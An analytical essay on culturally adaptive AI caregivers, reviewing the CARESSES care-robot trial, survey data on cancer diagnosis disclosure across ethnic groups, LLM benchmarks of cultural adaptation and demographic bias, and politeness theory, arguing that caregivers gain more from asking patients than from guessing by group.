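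They show both robots meeting a fictional Mrs Smith. The culture-aware robot waves, keeps its distance and asks whether it should call her Mrs Smith, since older English people usually prefer their surname. (In the project's 2017 scenario, the robot called her Dorothy, so the designers seem to have changed their minds about what older English women prefer.) It offers her *The Ladykillers*, which she loves, and moves on to the full English breakfast. The control robot makes a namaste gesture, comes up close and loudly says "Namaste auntie". It suggests *Rashomon*, and she has to scroll through a list of films she doesn't know before she finds *The Ladykillers*. The robot then asks if she likes Japanese food.

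The robots also differed in how they talked and learned. The control robot used only general sentences, and a limit on the depth of its conversations kept it from going into detail. It learned from a person's answers but didn't apply what it learned to related topics. Recchiuto and colleagues expected the two robots to choose similar topics and actions after enough time with the same person, because both would be relying on what that person had told them.

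The design was partly an ethical choice. A trial shouldn't knowingly give some people the worse treatment, so the designers wanted real uncertainty about which robot would do more good. But the design also limits what the comparison can show. A robot that calls an English widow "auntie" is acting on a random mix of cultural assumptions rather than none. If the culture-aware robot had clearly done better, that would have shown that matching manners are better than random ones, or perhaps just that people like a robot with more to say. A developer would probably want to know whether cultural knowledge works better than asking everyone how they would like to be addressed, remembering the answer and making no guesses, but the trial had no robot that did this.

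### Nine care homes, 33 residents

*The CARESSES study protocol* (Papadopoulos, Hill and colleagues, 2020) set a target of 45 residents, 15 each from the English, Indian and Japanese groups. The trial took place in 2019 in eight care homes in England and one in Japan. *The CARESSES Randomised Controlled Trial* (Papadopoulos, Castro and colleagues, 2021) reports that 33 residents completed the trial: 15 English, 15 Indian and 3 Japanese. The Indian residents all lived in England. The average age was 82, and 22 of the 33 were women.

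Care staff nominated 134 residents, and 99 were still eligible after screening for memory problems, aggression and frailty. Of these, 45 agreed to take part. Ten dropped out before the tests began, and two more left after one or two sessions with the control robot. The most common reason for declining was being too tired (14 people). Five weren't interested, and three were against robots in care homes.

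Interviews in Switzerland may help explain answers like these. For *Navigating the discourse on the use of social robot Pepper*, Wangmo, Sieber and colleagues (2026) interviewed 116 older people, family carers and professional carers and showed them a video of Pepper. Many thought very old people were too old for it. One nursing-home resident hoped not to live long enough to see such robots introduced. Others didn't want one yet but might accept it if they needed the help. German-speaking and French-speaking participants raised similar themes, and generation came up often. Hardly any of this is about greetings or films, so better cultural knowledge might not have persuaded these people. But they were reacting to a video, and some might have warmed to the robot itself.

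The CARESSES researchers divided the residents at random into three groups. Twelve had the culture-aware robot, eleven had the control robot, and ten had their usual care and no robot. Residents with a robot didn't know which version they had, and neither did the staff. These residents had six sessions of up to three hours each over two weeks. In the first session, a researcher taught them to use the robot. After that they used it alone in their rooms, while researchers watched by camera from nearby.

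In the first week, neither robot learned anything about the individual. The culture-aware robot relied on its information about the person's cultural group, and the control robot guessed at random. Researchers switched on learning for both robots in the second week, which left three sessions for the robots to adapt to each person. The feature meant to keep the robot from stereotyping people was therefore off for half of the trial.

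### What the scores show

The main measure of health was the SF-36, a questionnaire that gives scores from 0 to 100 on eight aspects of physical and mental health. The researchers also measured loneliness, and they asked residents who had a robot how culturally competent it seemed. These are the average scores before and after the two weeks, except that the first score for perceived competence is from the end of week one:

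| Measure | Culture-aware robot (12) | Control robot (11) | Usual care (10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional wellbeing | 83.0 → 89.3 | 74.2 → 74.9 | 82.8 → 67.6 |
| Mental health, total | 77.6 → 78.4 | 73.5 → 68.0 | 76.2 → 63.3 |
| Freedom from emotional limits on activities | 86.1 → 90.3 | 87.9 → 60.6 | 73.3 → 53.3 |
| Social functioning | 83.3 → 74.0 | 77.3 → 79.6 | 86.3 → 76.3 |
| General health | 70.4 → 59.2 | 59.6 → 59.1 | 72.0 → 70.0 |
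| Loneliness (8 to 32, lower is better) | 14.9 → 14.3 | 18.8 → 17.2 | 15.7 → 16.5 |
| Perceived cultural competence (0 to 28) | 20.8 → 22.4 | 19.5 → 21.3 | no robot |

The first row shows the main result. After adjusting for starting wellbeing, residents with the culture-aware robot ended with significantly better emotional wellbeing than residents with usual care (p = 0.019). So did the two robot groups combined (p = 0.031). Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the robots may improve older people's emotional wellbeing.

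Both results compare residents who had a robot with residents who didn't. The culture-aware group gained 6.3 points and the usual-care group lost 15.2, so the usual-care group's decline accounts for about 70 per cent of the gap between them. The standard deviation in the usual-care group also rose from 12.7 to 30.0, so its residents' scores can't all have fallen by a similar amount. Very large drops in two or three residents' scores would be enough to cause that increase.

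It isn't clear why people receiving usual care got so much worse in a fortnight. Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest that some residents may have wanted a robot and felt let down when others got one. The robot groups also had researchers visiting them, teaching them and standing by to help, which may have cheered them up whatever the robot said. The trial can't separate the effect of Pepper from the effect of the researchers' visits and support.

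Even the headline result is weaker evidence than its p-value suggests. The researchers compared the culture-aware group with usual care on twelve outcomes and found one significant difference. If the robot had no effect and the outcomes were independent, there would still be a 46 per cent chance of at least one significant difference. The outcomes overlap, so the real chance is lower. But a standard correction for twelve tests would require a p-value below about 0.004, much lower than the 0.019 they found.

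Comparing the two robots isolates the effect of cultural competence, and the trial found no significant difference between them on any outcome it reports. One of the closest results was the third row of the table, on how far emotional problems limit people's usual activities (p = 0.066). The culture-aware group's score improved slightly, while the control group's worsened by 27 points. That part of the SF-36 has only three yes-or-no questions, so among the control group's eleven people the decline amounts to nine changed answers. The usual-care group's score also worsened, by 20 points, so there is little reason to attribute the control group's decline to how its robot behaved.

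Total mental health seems to have come slightly closer to statistical significance, but the result for the two robots is unclear because the trial report is inconsistent. Its text gives F = 3.836 (p = 0.065) for the culture-aware robot against the control robot. (F compares the difference between groups with the variation within them.) But a table in the report gives the same figures for the culture-aware robot against usual care, for which the text gives F = 4.249 (p = 0.054).

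The table is probably right, because its effect size of 0.168 matches a comparison between the culture-aware and usual-care groups. The effect size for this kind of test is F / (F + n − 3), where n is the number of people compared. Those two groups have 22 people between them, which gives 0.168, while the two robot groups have 23, which would give 0.161. If the text has swapped its two results, the robots differed with p = 0.054. Neither version reaches the 0.05 threshold, but a reader who takes the near-miss as a hint that cultural competence helps may be relying on a number from a different comparison.

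If near-misses count, so should the ones that went against the culture-aware robot. General health fell by 11 points in the culture-aware group and hardly moved in the others. Social functioning fell by 9 points with the culture-aware robot and rose a little with the control robot. Loneliness improved more with the control robot, though those residents were lonelier to begin with. These results are poor grounds for concluding that cultural competence damages people's health, because averages in groups this small shift a good deal by chance. Chance could equally explain the changes the designers were hoping for.

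The residents rated the two robots similarly for cultural competence. After two weeks they gave the culture-aware robot 22.4 out of 28 and the control robot 21.3, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. Papadopoulos and colleagues write that the culture-aware group improved more overall between the first and second weeks. By their own totals the control robot improved slightly more, by 1.8 points against 1.6, although the culture-aware robot did better on three of the four subscales. It is a little surprising that a robot whose manners were random did so well. Perhaps the residents were being polite, or didn't expect much from a machine. They may also have valued being asked about themselves, which both robots did.

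The trial was too small to provide much evidence about whether cultural competence makes a difference. A simple comparison of 12 people with 11 has at least an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if the true difference is about 1.2 standard deviations or more. Few changes to a robot's small talk would have an effect that large. The researchers had two robots in England and ten months, and they said in advance that the trial was too small to be more than preliminary.

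*The CARESSES trial and results* (Papadopoulos, 2022) also covers people's satisfaction with the robots and attitudes towards them. Under the protocol, researchers interviewed residents and relatives about whether the robot seemed culturally competent, whether they accepted its help, and how it affected their independence. For a trial of this size, such interviews may well be more useful than average scores. An English resident could explain whether a namaste had offended her, amused her or made no impression, which a score of 21 out of 28 doesn't show.

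### What the robots left alone

Nearly all the adaptations the trial tested involved manner or entertainment, where a wrong guess does little harm. The culture-aware robot changed its greetings, its volume, how close it stood, its topics of conversation and the activities it suggested. It could talk about food and clothes, play music, help a resident get ready for prayer, and call her family.

The project had planned medication reminders, and in the scenario with Mrs Smith the robot reminds her to take her diabetes tablets. The researchers left these reminders out of the trial because of ethical concerns, which was probably the right choice for a prototype in the rooms of frail people. But it meant the robots never had to adapt in the one planned function where a mistake could have put someone in hospital.

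The robots didn't handle diagnoses either, and no guideline told them to treat a resident's relatives as the people in charge. Culture affects what the robot suggests, but the user decides what it does for her, whatever her culture. Sgorbissa and colleagues state that she "always has the last word" in this choice. The guidelines also have the robot ask permission before entering a bedroom, whichever group the resident belongs to. The designers kept these commitments fixed in a robot meant to adapt to culture, and they don't seem to have found this difficult.

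The researchers considered ethics while the robot was still in development and easy to change. Battistuzzi, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2018), in *Embedding ethics in the design of culturally competent socially assistive robots*, took the main ethical concepts from Alzheimer Europe's guidelines on assistive technology for people with dementia and used them to review the scenarios. The trial protocol lists nine themes, including privacy, dignity, stigma, attachment to the robot and the risk that it replaces human contact. The researchers stayed with residents who were sad to lose the robot, and telephoned one week and three weeks later to check on them.

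The list includes "autonomy" and "culturally determined values and preferences" as separate themes. They rarely conflict over films or breakfasts, because the robot can offer an option based on the resident's culture and the resident can decline it. They can conflict when a custom gives the decision to someone other than the resident.

The researchers met this problem while recruiting, when three residents didn't take part because their families refused consent. The three had passed a screening for cognitive competence, and under the protocol, residents give consent themselves, though they are encouraged to discuss it with relatives. Papadopoulos and colleagues don't say whether the three wanted a robot, or why their families' refusal was enough to keep them out of the trial.

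The researchers also kept the initial screening from residents for their own good. Staff nominated and screened people without asking them first, because asking might have confused or upset some of them and disappointed others who were not then invited. This is a very mild case, and an ethics committee approved the study, but the reasoning is close to that of Mrs Lin's son, who wants to spare his mother distress by keeping something from her.

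If Mrs Lin asked a CARESSES robot what the doctor had found, the rule that the user has the last word would seem to mean it should answer her. But the designers wrote that rule for choosing between activities such as cooking and prayer, and never had to decide whether it covers a biopsy result.

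## What a patient's culture does and does not predict

When a CARESSES robot guessed wrong about someone's taste in films, the person could correct it and lose only a minute of conversation. An AI caregiver's guess, based on Mrs Lin's background, about whether she wants to hear her biopsy result would have to be much more reliable. Researchers have asked people of different backgrounds what a doctor should tell a cancer patient, and their answers suggest roughly how often such a guess would be wrong.

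### Eight hundred people in Los Angeles

For *Ethnicity and Attitudes Toward Patient Autonomy* (1995), Blackhall, Murphy and colleagues surveyed 800 people aged 65 and over at 31 senior citizen centres in Los Angeles County, 200 from each of four ethnic groups. The interviewers shared the ethnic background of the people they interviewed, and all the Korean and Mexican Americans chose to answer in their native language. The interviewers described a patient whose cancer has spread and can't be cured. They asked whether the doctor should tell the patient that they have cancer, whether the doctor should tell the patient that they will probably die, and who should decide about life support.

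| Group | Tell the patient it is cancer | Tell the patient that death is likely | Patient should decide about life support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean American | 47% | 35% | 28% |
| Mexican American | 65% | 48% | 41% |
| European American | 87% | 69% | 65% |
| African American | 89% | 63% | 60% |

At least 90 per cent of every group thought the doctor should tell the family, so the groups disagreed only about whether the doctor should tell the patient. Ethnicity predicted people's answers better than age, religion, income or schooling.

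There were also large differences within the groups. Among Mexican Americans, 79 per cent of those with roughly seven or more years of schooling favoured disclosing the diagnosis, compared with 57 per cent of the rest. Blackhall and colleagues also measured *acculturation*, here meaning how far people used English, followed English-language media and mixed with "Anglos". Of the more acculturated Mexican Americans, 83 per cent favoured telling the patient, against 60 per cent of the others. Among those with an income of at least $10,000 a year it was 93 per cent, which is higher than the figure for European Americans. (The percentages imply that only about 25 of the 200 had that much income, so the 93 is rough.)

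Among the Korean Americans, only 25 per cent of those over 80 wanted the doctor to disclose the diagnosis, against 52 per cent of the younger ones. The researchers couldn't test whether acculturation affected this preference because everyone in the group scored low on it, although two-thirds had lived in the United States for more than ten years. So even if Mrs Lin has lived in Manchester for forty years, her assistant can't infer that she shares her English neighbours' views.

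European Americans weren't uniform either. Of the Jewish respondents, 52 per cent thought the doctor should disclose a terminal prognosis, compared with 75 per cent of the others. A caregiver that looked up cultural information only for immigrants would miss this difference.

### What people want for themselves

The survey asked what a doctor should do for a patient in general, and people may want something different for themselves. For *A Discourse of Relationships in Bioethics* (1998), Frank, Blackhall and colleagues held two-hour interviews with 80 of the 800 respondents, partly because the Korean Americans' answers had seemed contradictory. The Korean Americans strongly favoured life support in general but strongly opposed it for themselves.

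Mrs Kim, a 79-year-old who had moved from Seoul twelve years earlier, explained how someone could approve of life support in general but not want it for themselves. She would ask doctors to keep her husband or child alive so that she could have them even a little longer. If she were dying and treatment meant pain, she would rather die sooner. But she thought her children should decide, and that they might well ask for the treatment. A caregiver that knew only her general view of life support would have been wrong about what she wanted for herself. Even if it had known that, it could still have been wrong about who she thought should decide.

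Her general view about cancer matched her own experience. Her children had hidden her diagnosis from her until about two years after her operation, and she told the interviewer that they had done a good thing. Frank and colleagues chose her because her survey answers were typical of the Korean Americans, so her story helps to explain the majority view. It doesn't show how many of the 47 per cent who favoured telling a patient would want to be told themselves.

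In *Disclosure of cancer diagnosis and prognosis*, a survey of 246 Japanese adults with an average age of 50, 85 per cent wanted full disclosure of the diagnosis if they had cancer, but only 32 per cent wanted an immediate and full account of how long they could expect to live. Sorting patients into those who want the truth and those who don't is therefore a little crude, since many of these people wanted to know their diagnosis but not, or not yet, how long they had to live.

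Lou and Liu (2022), in *To Tell or Not to Tell*, surveyed 571 older people in Shanghai and sorted them statistically into three types. About a third wanted control over their own diagnosis, and half held conflicting values. Yet doctors in China typically tell the family about a critical illness and let them decide whether to tell the patient.

The Los Angeles figures are also three decades old, and norms about disclosure can change in less time than that. Blackhall and colleagues cite a 1961 survey in which 90 per cent of American doctors did not tell patients that they had cancer. By 1979, 97 per cent had a policy of telling them. *Understanding the Influence of Culture on End-of-Life, Palliative, and Hospice Care* describes a survey by Morita and colleagues in which doctors in Japan, Taiwan and Korea gave more weight to patient autonomy than doctors there had in the past.

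Newer research on Korean Americans hasn't replaced the old figures. *End-of-life care among Koreans in critical care and community-dwelling Korean Americans* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 26 American studies going back to 1996. Most of them put hypothetical questions to first-generation, Korean-speaking older adults, and none took place in a hospital. A developer therefore has very little evidence about what a 50-year-old Korean American born in California would prefer once she is actually ill.

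*United States Acculturation and Cancer Patients’ End-of-Life Care* followed 171 terminally ill cancer patients and the people caring for them. Patients with more "Americanized" caregivers were somewhat more likely to want information about their prognosis, but the confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 1.00, which would mean no effect, to 1.72. This result concerns the caregiver's acculturation rather than the patient's, so the link might reflect the household as much as the patient's own views.

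### What the percentages are worth for one patient

Suppose the Los Angeles answers are exactly what each person would want for herself, which is the assumption most favorable to the guess. A caregiver would still act against the wishes of 47 in 100 Korean Americans if it withheld the diagnosis from all of them, and 53 in 100 if it told all of them.

Knowing a patient's ethnic group helps only a little in predicting whether they want to be told their diagnosis. If a caregiver told all 800 people in the survey, it would go against the wishes of about 224 of them. If it followed the majority view in each group, it would withhold the diagnosis only from the Korean Americans, and would still go against the wishes of about 212 people. Ethnicity was the strongest predictor in the survey, but using it would prevent only about 12 mistakes in 800. It would also change who is wronged, because 106 Korean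 Americans would get what they wanted, while the other 94, who wanted to know, would not be told.

A caregiver might hope to do better by combining the group figure with something the patient has said. Imagine that a Korean American woman remarks, "My son takes care of all that." Suppose that 30 per cent of the people who prefer nondisclosure would say this at some point, and 10 per cent of those who favour telling. The remark is then three times as likely to come from someone who prefers nondisclosure, and the chance that she favours telling falls from 47 per cent to

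47 / (47 + 53 × 3) ≈ 0.23.

A caregiver that withheld the news for this reason would act against the wishes of nearly one in four of the women who made the remark, which is too many when it could have asked them.

To bring the chance below 5 per cent, someone who prefers nondisclosure would have to be about 17 times as likely to make the remark as someone who doesn't, and it is hard to think of a casual comment that informative. Several weaker hints could together be as informative if they were independent. But a woman who lets her son deal with the doctors probably lets him deal with the bank as well, so a caregiver that counts these as separate pieces of evidence will become too confident.

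A plain answer to a direct question could be strong enough evidence. Suppose that, when asked, 95 of every 100 women who would rather not know say so, and 5 of every 100 who do want to know mistakenly say the same. With these invented numbers, the answer is 19 times as likely to come from a woman who would rather not know, and the chance that a woman who gives it favours telling drops to about 4.5 per cent.

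If a disease is more common among people of some ancestry, a doctor may reasonably test them for it sooner. I think using group statistics to guess a patient's preferences is different, mostly because of what other evidence is available. A patient usually can't tell her doctor whether she carries a gene, but she can usually say whether she wants to hear her results. Relying on the group figure when she could have answered is stereotyping, even if the figure is accurate.

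The group figure still shows that a caregiver needs to ask. A designer who assumed that everybody wants the whole truth immediately might change the design after learning that 53 per cent of one group thought otherwise. And since 13 per cent of the European Americans also opposed telling the patient, the caregiver should ask everyone. Blackhall and colleagues likewise advise doctors to ask patients whether they want to be informed and to make decisions, or would rather leave this to their families.

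### Can a language model pick up norms from conversation?

An AI caregiver that has talked to a patient for months can draw on much more than her ethnicity. Varadarajan, Yerukola and colleagues (2026) tested in *CCBENCH* whether language models use such conversations. They created 60 fictional patients, ten from each of six cultures: Afghan, Burmese, Chinese, Māori, Nepali and Vietnamese. The cultural norms came from Mosaica, a collection of cultural profiles, and each norm was linked to one or more values.

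Each persona holds a random selection of her culture's values. She follows a norm if she holds most of the values behind it, avoids it if she rejects most of them, and is neutral if she holds as many as she rejects. For example, one Afghan norm is that a person may hesitate to ask questions, out of respect for authority and politeness. A persona who holds both values follows the norm, a persona who holds neither avoids it, and a persona who holds just one is neutral. This is a sensible way to stop a model from scoring well just by recognising the culture, because two Afghan personas can want opposite things.

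OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then wrote 18 past conversations between each persona and an assistant, three about health and fifteen about other things. The researchers removed statements such as "I am from Nepal" but kept clues such as a "namaste". The models under test read these conversations and answered 52 questions from real health forums. GPT-5.2 also wrote a checklist of how an answer should accommodate each persona's norms, and marked the answers against it. Its own results were as follows:

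| What GPT-5.2 was working from | Adapted to norms the persona followed | Adapted to norms the persona avoided |
|---|---|---|
| The health question alone | 3.5% | 47.3% |
| Past conversations as well | 6.5% | 51.7% |
| Past conversations, with instructions to look for cultural cues | 10.3% | 52.5% |
| A list of the persona's norms | 22.2% | 50.9% |

GPT-5.2's score of 51.7 per cent overstates how well it detects that someone has rejected a custom. It scored 47.3 per cent when it was given no information about the persona, so the conversations added only 4.4 points. If a persona doesn't want her elders involved in her treatment, an answer that never mentions elders can satisfy her checklist by accident. Varadarajan and colleagues call this a "Western default", meaning that the model gives everyone roughly the answer that would suit a Western patient, and this happens to suit people who have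 rejected their own culture's norms.

An older study gives this explanation some support. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023) found that GPT models' answers to questions about values tended to resemble those of Western cultures when the prompt named no other culture. Naming one often helped, but for 19 to 29 per cent of countries and territories it didn't help or made things worse. "Western" may be slightly too specific for the CCBENCH result, though, since an answer about a rash might leave out halal food and herbal medicine just because it is short.

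The checklists may also explain some of the low scores. The average Chinese persona follows about eight norms and avoids about eight more, so an answer has to accommodate some sixteen preferences to satisfy the whole checklist. One Chinese norm is to avoid appointments on dates containing the number 4, and another concerns keeping the body intact after death. A good reply to someone with a skin complaint would probably not mention organ donation, even though GPT-5.2 had rated every question relevant to more than 90 per cent of the norms.

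The marking is unreliable too. On a sample of 50 answers, the AI judge agreed with one human annotator 64 per cent of the time and with the other 62 per cent, while the two humans agreed with each other 74 per cent of the time. Random marking would produce 50 per cent agreement. The comparison between rows is more reliable than any single figure because the same judge marked them all. OpenAI has since released newer models, which may make better use of a long history.

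The last row is still worrying. Even when GPT-5.2 had a list of what the persona wanted, it adapted to only about a fifth of the norms she followed. An AI caregiver could therefore ask a patient the right questions, record her answers correctly, and then give her much the same advice as it gives everyone else.

### Norms that a caregiver shouldn't simply follow

Varadarajan and colleagues count an answer as competent when it aligns with the persona's preference. This seems right for halal food, but much less clearly right for the norm of hesitating to ask questions. A caregiver that went along with the hesitation would explain the tablets once and take the patient's silence as understanding, and she might go home without knowing that she mustn't take them with alcohol.

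A good caregiver would notice the patient's hesitation and make up for it by explaining more than she asked about and checking that she understood. Under the Māori version of the norm in CCBENCH, the AI should check for understanding. *Designing Beyond Language* (2025) is an interview study with patient navigators, who help people with limited English get health care. The navigators describe the same deference as a problem, saying that respect for authority discourages their clients from asking questions or contradicting anyone. Their advice includes watching for nonverbal signs of discomfort.

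Other entries raise the same difficulty. Some Chinese and Vietnamese personas stop taking prescribed medicine once their symptoms fade. Some Afghan personas agree to a treatment plan out of politeness without intending to follow it, and several cultures' lists include playing down pain. One Afghan entry is a diet high in sugar and low in water, with a note that it could affect diabetes. This diet is a habit and perhaps a health problem, but hardly a shared expectation about how to behave.

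In Leininger's terms, a nurse might preserve the halal diet, negotiate over herbal remedies, and try to change the habit of stopping medicine early. A single score for following norms can't distinguish these responses. The checklists might have handled some of these entries well, since a recommendation to "accommodate" early stopping could mean explaining why the full course matters. But that answer wouldn't follow the norm, so calling the result a "follow rate" would be misleading. If a developer trained a model to raise this number without looking at the individual norms, the model might become more accepting of skipped tablets.

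### Guessing from names and dialect

Language models also react to clues the patient never meant to give. In *Presumed Cultural Identity* (2025), Pawar, Arora and colleagues tested 900 names from 30 cultures and found that models made culture-specific suggestions from a name alone. A name is poor evidence of a patient's culture, since "Lee" can be an English, Chinese or Korean surname, and a woman may have taken hers from a husband whose culture she never shared. In *Obscured but Not Erased* (2025), replacing a stated nationality with a name typical of that nationality reduced models' stereotyped errors but didn't eliminate them.

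Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, compared several kinds of demographic clue using 14.8 million prompts. They asked three models, including GPT-5.2, for advice about health, salaries and the law, on questions where the right answer never depended on race. In a typical health prompt, the user had been losing weight for two days without explanation and asked whether to see a doctor. The researchers signalled that the user was Black or white through a first name, earlier conversations or an explicit label. They also rewrote prompts in African American English.

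They measured how much each clue shifted the model's answer to each prompt, then compared the shifts. With the same kind of clue, the shifts for Black and white users were almost identical (a correlation of 0.98). With different clues for the same race, the correlation was only 0.66. So how the user's race came up mattered more than which race it was. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, by Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, compared six clues across seven models and also found that the choice of clue could change the conclusions about bias.

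This makes it hard to test whether an AI caregiver stereotypes people. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task that Tonneau and colleagues examined, tests using at least one clue to a user's race suggested that the model favoured Black users, while tests using another suggested that it favoured white users. A company that tested its caregiver only with first names might find almost no difference between groups and conclude too quickly that patients' backgrounds don't affect its advice.

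It wouldn't be enough to check whether the model has worked out who the patient is, either. One of the models, OLMo2, never identified a user as Black from dialect, yet dialect shifted its answers more than it did for the other two. The model seems to have responded to the wording itself. (The study covered only American users, and allowed only yes-or-no answers or a single number, so it doesn't show how a long conversation would go.)

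The model understands some patients less well than others, which is a more basic problem for them than stereotyping. In *MedRoundsQA* (2026), models diagnosed simulated patients less accurately when the patients had limited fluency, and the patients' level of education affected accuracy even more. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) reports that clinical models lose accuracy when patients describe an illness in their own words.

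One method in that paper instructs a model to reduce the patient's story to clinical facts before answering. The model must remove all cultural references, including herbal tea and home remedies, and any mention of relatives who urged the patient to seek care. This might prevent some stereotyping, but a caregiver that ignores everything cultural about a patient also loses medical information and will sometimes miss what is wrong with her. Some herbal remedies interact with prescription drugs, and a mother who insisted on a hospital visit may have noticed something that the patient didn't mention.

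### Guessing, asking and learning over time

Guessing is reasonable when a mistake would do little harm and the patient can notice it. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026), a developer's account of its own phone agent, describes a safety call during a heatwave. The agent introduced itself in English, the patient answered in Spanish that they spoke no English, and the agent switched to Spanish for the rest of the call. It corrected its wrong guess without needing to assume anything about the patient's culture. The developer chose to report this one success, so it doesn't show how often the switch works.

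Asking gives the caregiver better evidence, but it takes up the patient's time and the answer isn't always clear. According to the norm lists in CCBENCH, some Burmese, Nepali and Vietnamese patients say "yes" to show that they are listening, whether or not they agree. If Mrs Lin did the same, her "yes" to "Shall I leave the results to your son?" would be very weak evidence that she agreed. A question that offers two real alternatives works better for everyone, so a developer doesn't need to know which patients have this habit.

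The software also has to recognise when to ask. *HerHealthEval* (2026), a test of how models understand women's questions about their health, cites research that divides this into several skills: recognising uncertainty, identifying missing information, asking for it, and responding well to the answer. These skills are still difficult to build into dialogue systems. The same paper does not treat a person's language as a proxy for her culture, which is a good rule for a caregiver too.

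Learning over time spares the patient a lot of questions, and it may be the best of the three for meals, music and forms of address. But it can't correct a decision to withhold a result, and what the caregiver learns about one subject may not apply to another. After two years, the assistant might know that Mrs Lin likes rice porridge when she is ill and leaves the gas bill to her son, but neither fact reveals much about what she wants to know about cancer.

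Her question about what the doctor found is better evidence. Suppose the assistant started from the 47 per cent figure for Korean Americans, for want of a better one, and that someone who wants to know is five times as likely to ask such a question as someone who doesn't. The chance that she wants to know would rise to about 82 per cent. That is a strong reason not to assume that her son speaks for her. But she may have asked in the hope of hearing that it was nothing, and the assistant can find out by asking how much she would like to hear.

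## Politeness: changing the manner without changing the message

If an assistant asks Mrs Lin in Mandarin how much she would like to hear, it will probably have to choose between two words for "you", the familiar *nǐ* and the respectful *nín*. The wrong one might annoy her, but it wouldn't mislead her. Some other changes of manner could mislead her, such as phrasing a warning so gently that she doesn't recognise it as one.

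### Face and the weight of a request

The linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson first published the best-known theory of politeness in 1978. It is based on *face*, the public self-image that people want others to respect. *Positive face* is the wish to be liked and approved of, and *negative face* is the wish to be left free to act. Ordinary remarks often threaten one or the other. "You've put on weight" threatens positive face, and "Take your tablets" threatens negative face. Brown and Levinson call such remarks *face-threatening acts* and explain politeness as a way of softening them.

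They suggest that a speaker works out how much softening is needed by adding three things:

W = D + P + R

W, the weight of the threat, depends on D, the social distance between speaker and hearer; P, the hearer's power over the speaker; and R, how large an imposition the act counts as in their culture. When W is low, the speaker can be blunt ("Take your tablets"). As W rises, the speaker moves to friendly requests ("Let's get those tablets done, shall we?"), then respectful ones ("Could I ask you to take your tablets?"), then hints ("It's gone nine o'clock"), and says nothing if W is high enough.

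Suppose that for a care robot and its patient, social distance (D) and relative power (P) are both 2, a reminder to drink water is an imposition of 1, and a question about incontinence is an imposition of 4. The weights are then 5 and 8, so the robot should approach incontinence more delicately, as most nurses would. But the formula leaves out the harm done if the patient misunderstands. Telling someone to drop everything and phone a clinic is a large imposition, so a robot following the formula alone would only hint at one of the most urgent messages a caregiver has. Brown and Levinson avoid this result by treating urgency separately, since people don't find an urgent warning like "Watch out!" rude.

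A hint also lets both people pretend that nothing was asked. When the CARESSES robot mentions to Mrs Yamada that a video call is possible, she can let the remark pass without refusing anyone, and she misses only a call. Hinting works well for an offer like this, but it is a poor way to tell a patient that her medication is dangerous, because she could be harmed if she let the remark pass.

### Politeness as knowing one's place

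Scholars of Japanese and Chinese objected that Brown and Levinson had described politeness as a calculation by the speaker, when much of it isn't. Yoshiko Matsumoto's example was the sentence "Today is Saturday". A Japanese speaker has to end it with *da*, *desu* or *de gozaimasu*, depending on who is listening, even though saying it threatens nobody. Sachiko Ide called this kind of politeness *wakimae*, usually translated as "discernment". For example, a student reporting that a professor has read a book uses an honorific verb because that is how students speak of professors.

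Matsumoto also doubted that Japanese speakers care so much about being left alone. People meeting for the first time say *yoroshiku onegaishimasu*, roughly "please treat me well". This request would be an imposition under the theory, but it is polite because the speaker acknowledges depending on the other person.

Yueguo Gu made a related argument in 1990, describing Chinese politeness as a set of moral expectations that include respect, modesty and warmth. A guest who declines an invitation to stay for dinner may well be doing so out of modesty, and a host who then presses the guest to stay is being warm.

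Atsushi Fukada and Noriko Asato defended the formula in 2004. They argued that if the listener is distant and powerful, D and P are already high, so even a remark about Saturday calls for respect. This preserves the formula, but the idea of a face-threatening act then explains very little, because the remark threatens no one. The critics can overstate their case too, since people also use honorifics deliberately, not just because the relationship requires them, as when a wife turns icily formal in the middle of an argument.

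The objection means that designers can't give a Japanese-speaking robot a culturally neutral setting, because the verbs it uses imply a social relationship with the patient. Someone has to decide whether it talks like a nurse, a shop assistant or a grandchild.

Gu's dinner guest raises a different problem. If a patient turns down help with her bath, she may mean it, or she may expect to be asked again. Offering a second time does little harm, but a caregiver that treats her first "no" as a disguised "yes" could override a real refusal. So it should probably ask once more and then accept the answer, whatever it knows about her background.

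### Titles, touch, silence and delicate subjects

A language model can learn the words that mark respect without learning when people use them. Shailya, Jaiswal and colleagues (2026), in *Building a Cultural Perspective on Doctor-Patient Conversations*, compared recorded Telugu consultations with ones Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash wrote when told to make an Indian doctor and patient behave appropriately for their culture. They had no recordings of American consultations, so they instead used dialogues health professionals had written from real clinical notes.

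| Share of turns | Recorded, Telugu | Written by Gemini, Telugu | Written by professionals, US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient addresses the doctor as "sir", "doctor" or similar | 16.7% | 36.4% | 2.2% |
| Doctor instructs or asks a closed question without giving a reason | 58% | 22% | 20% |
| Doctor expresses empathy | 3.3% | 41.2% | 18.3% |

Gemini's Indian dialogues used "sir" and "doctor" twice as often as its American ones, but the doctor gave instructions about as often in both and soothed patients much more in the Indian ones. In some of the Indian dialogues, the doctor also called patients "brother", "sister" or "son" when the word didn't fit their sex or age. Even if it sounds friendly, the wrong kinship term is a mistake about who the patient is, because these terms place people in a relationship.

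The table is also evidence against the idea that politeness in Asia means indirectness. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, warns that models trained mostly on English tend to default to English-speaking norms of directness, but here the Indian doctors were direct and the model made their turns less so. Another model, GPT-5.1, labelled the turns, and its labels agreed well with those of two human annotators on a small sample. These results don't show that the patients liked the doctors' directness. All the recordings came from one provider, and the doctors may have been brisk because other patients were waiting, not because of their culture. An AI caregiver without that time pressure has less reason to be brisk.

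Touch is harder to adapt than speech because the patient can't correct it until it has happened. A robot can ask every patient "May I take your arm?" with little downside. It is also worth asking a patient directly whether she would rather have a woman help her wash.

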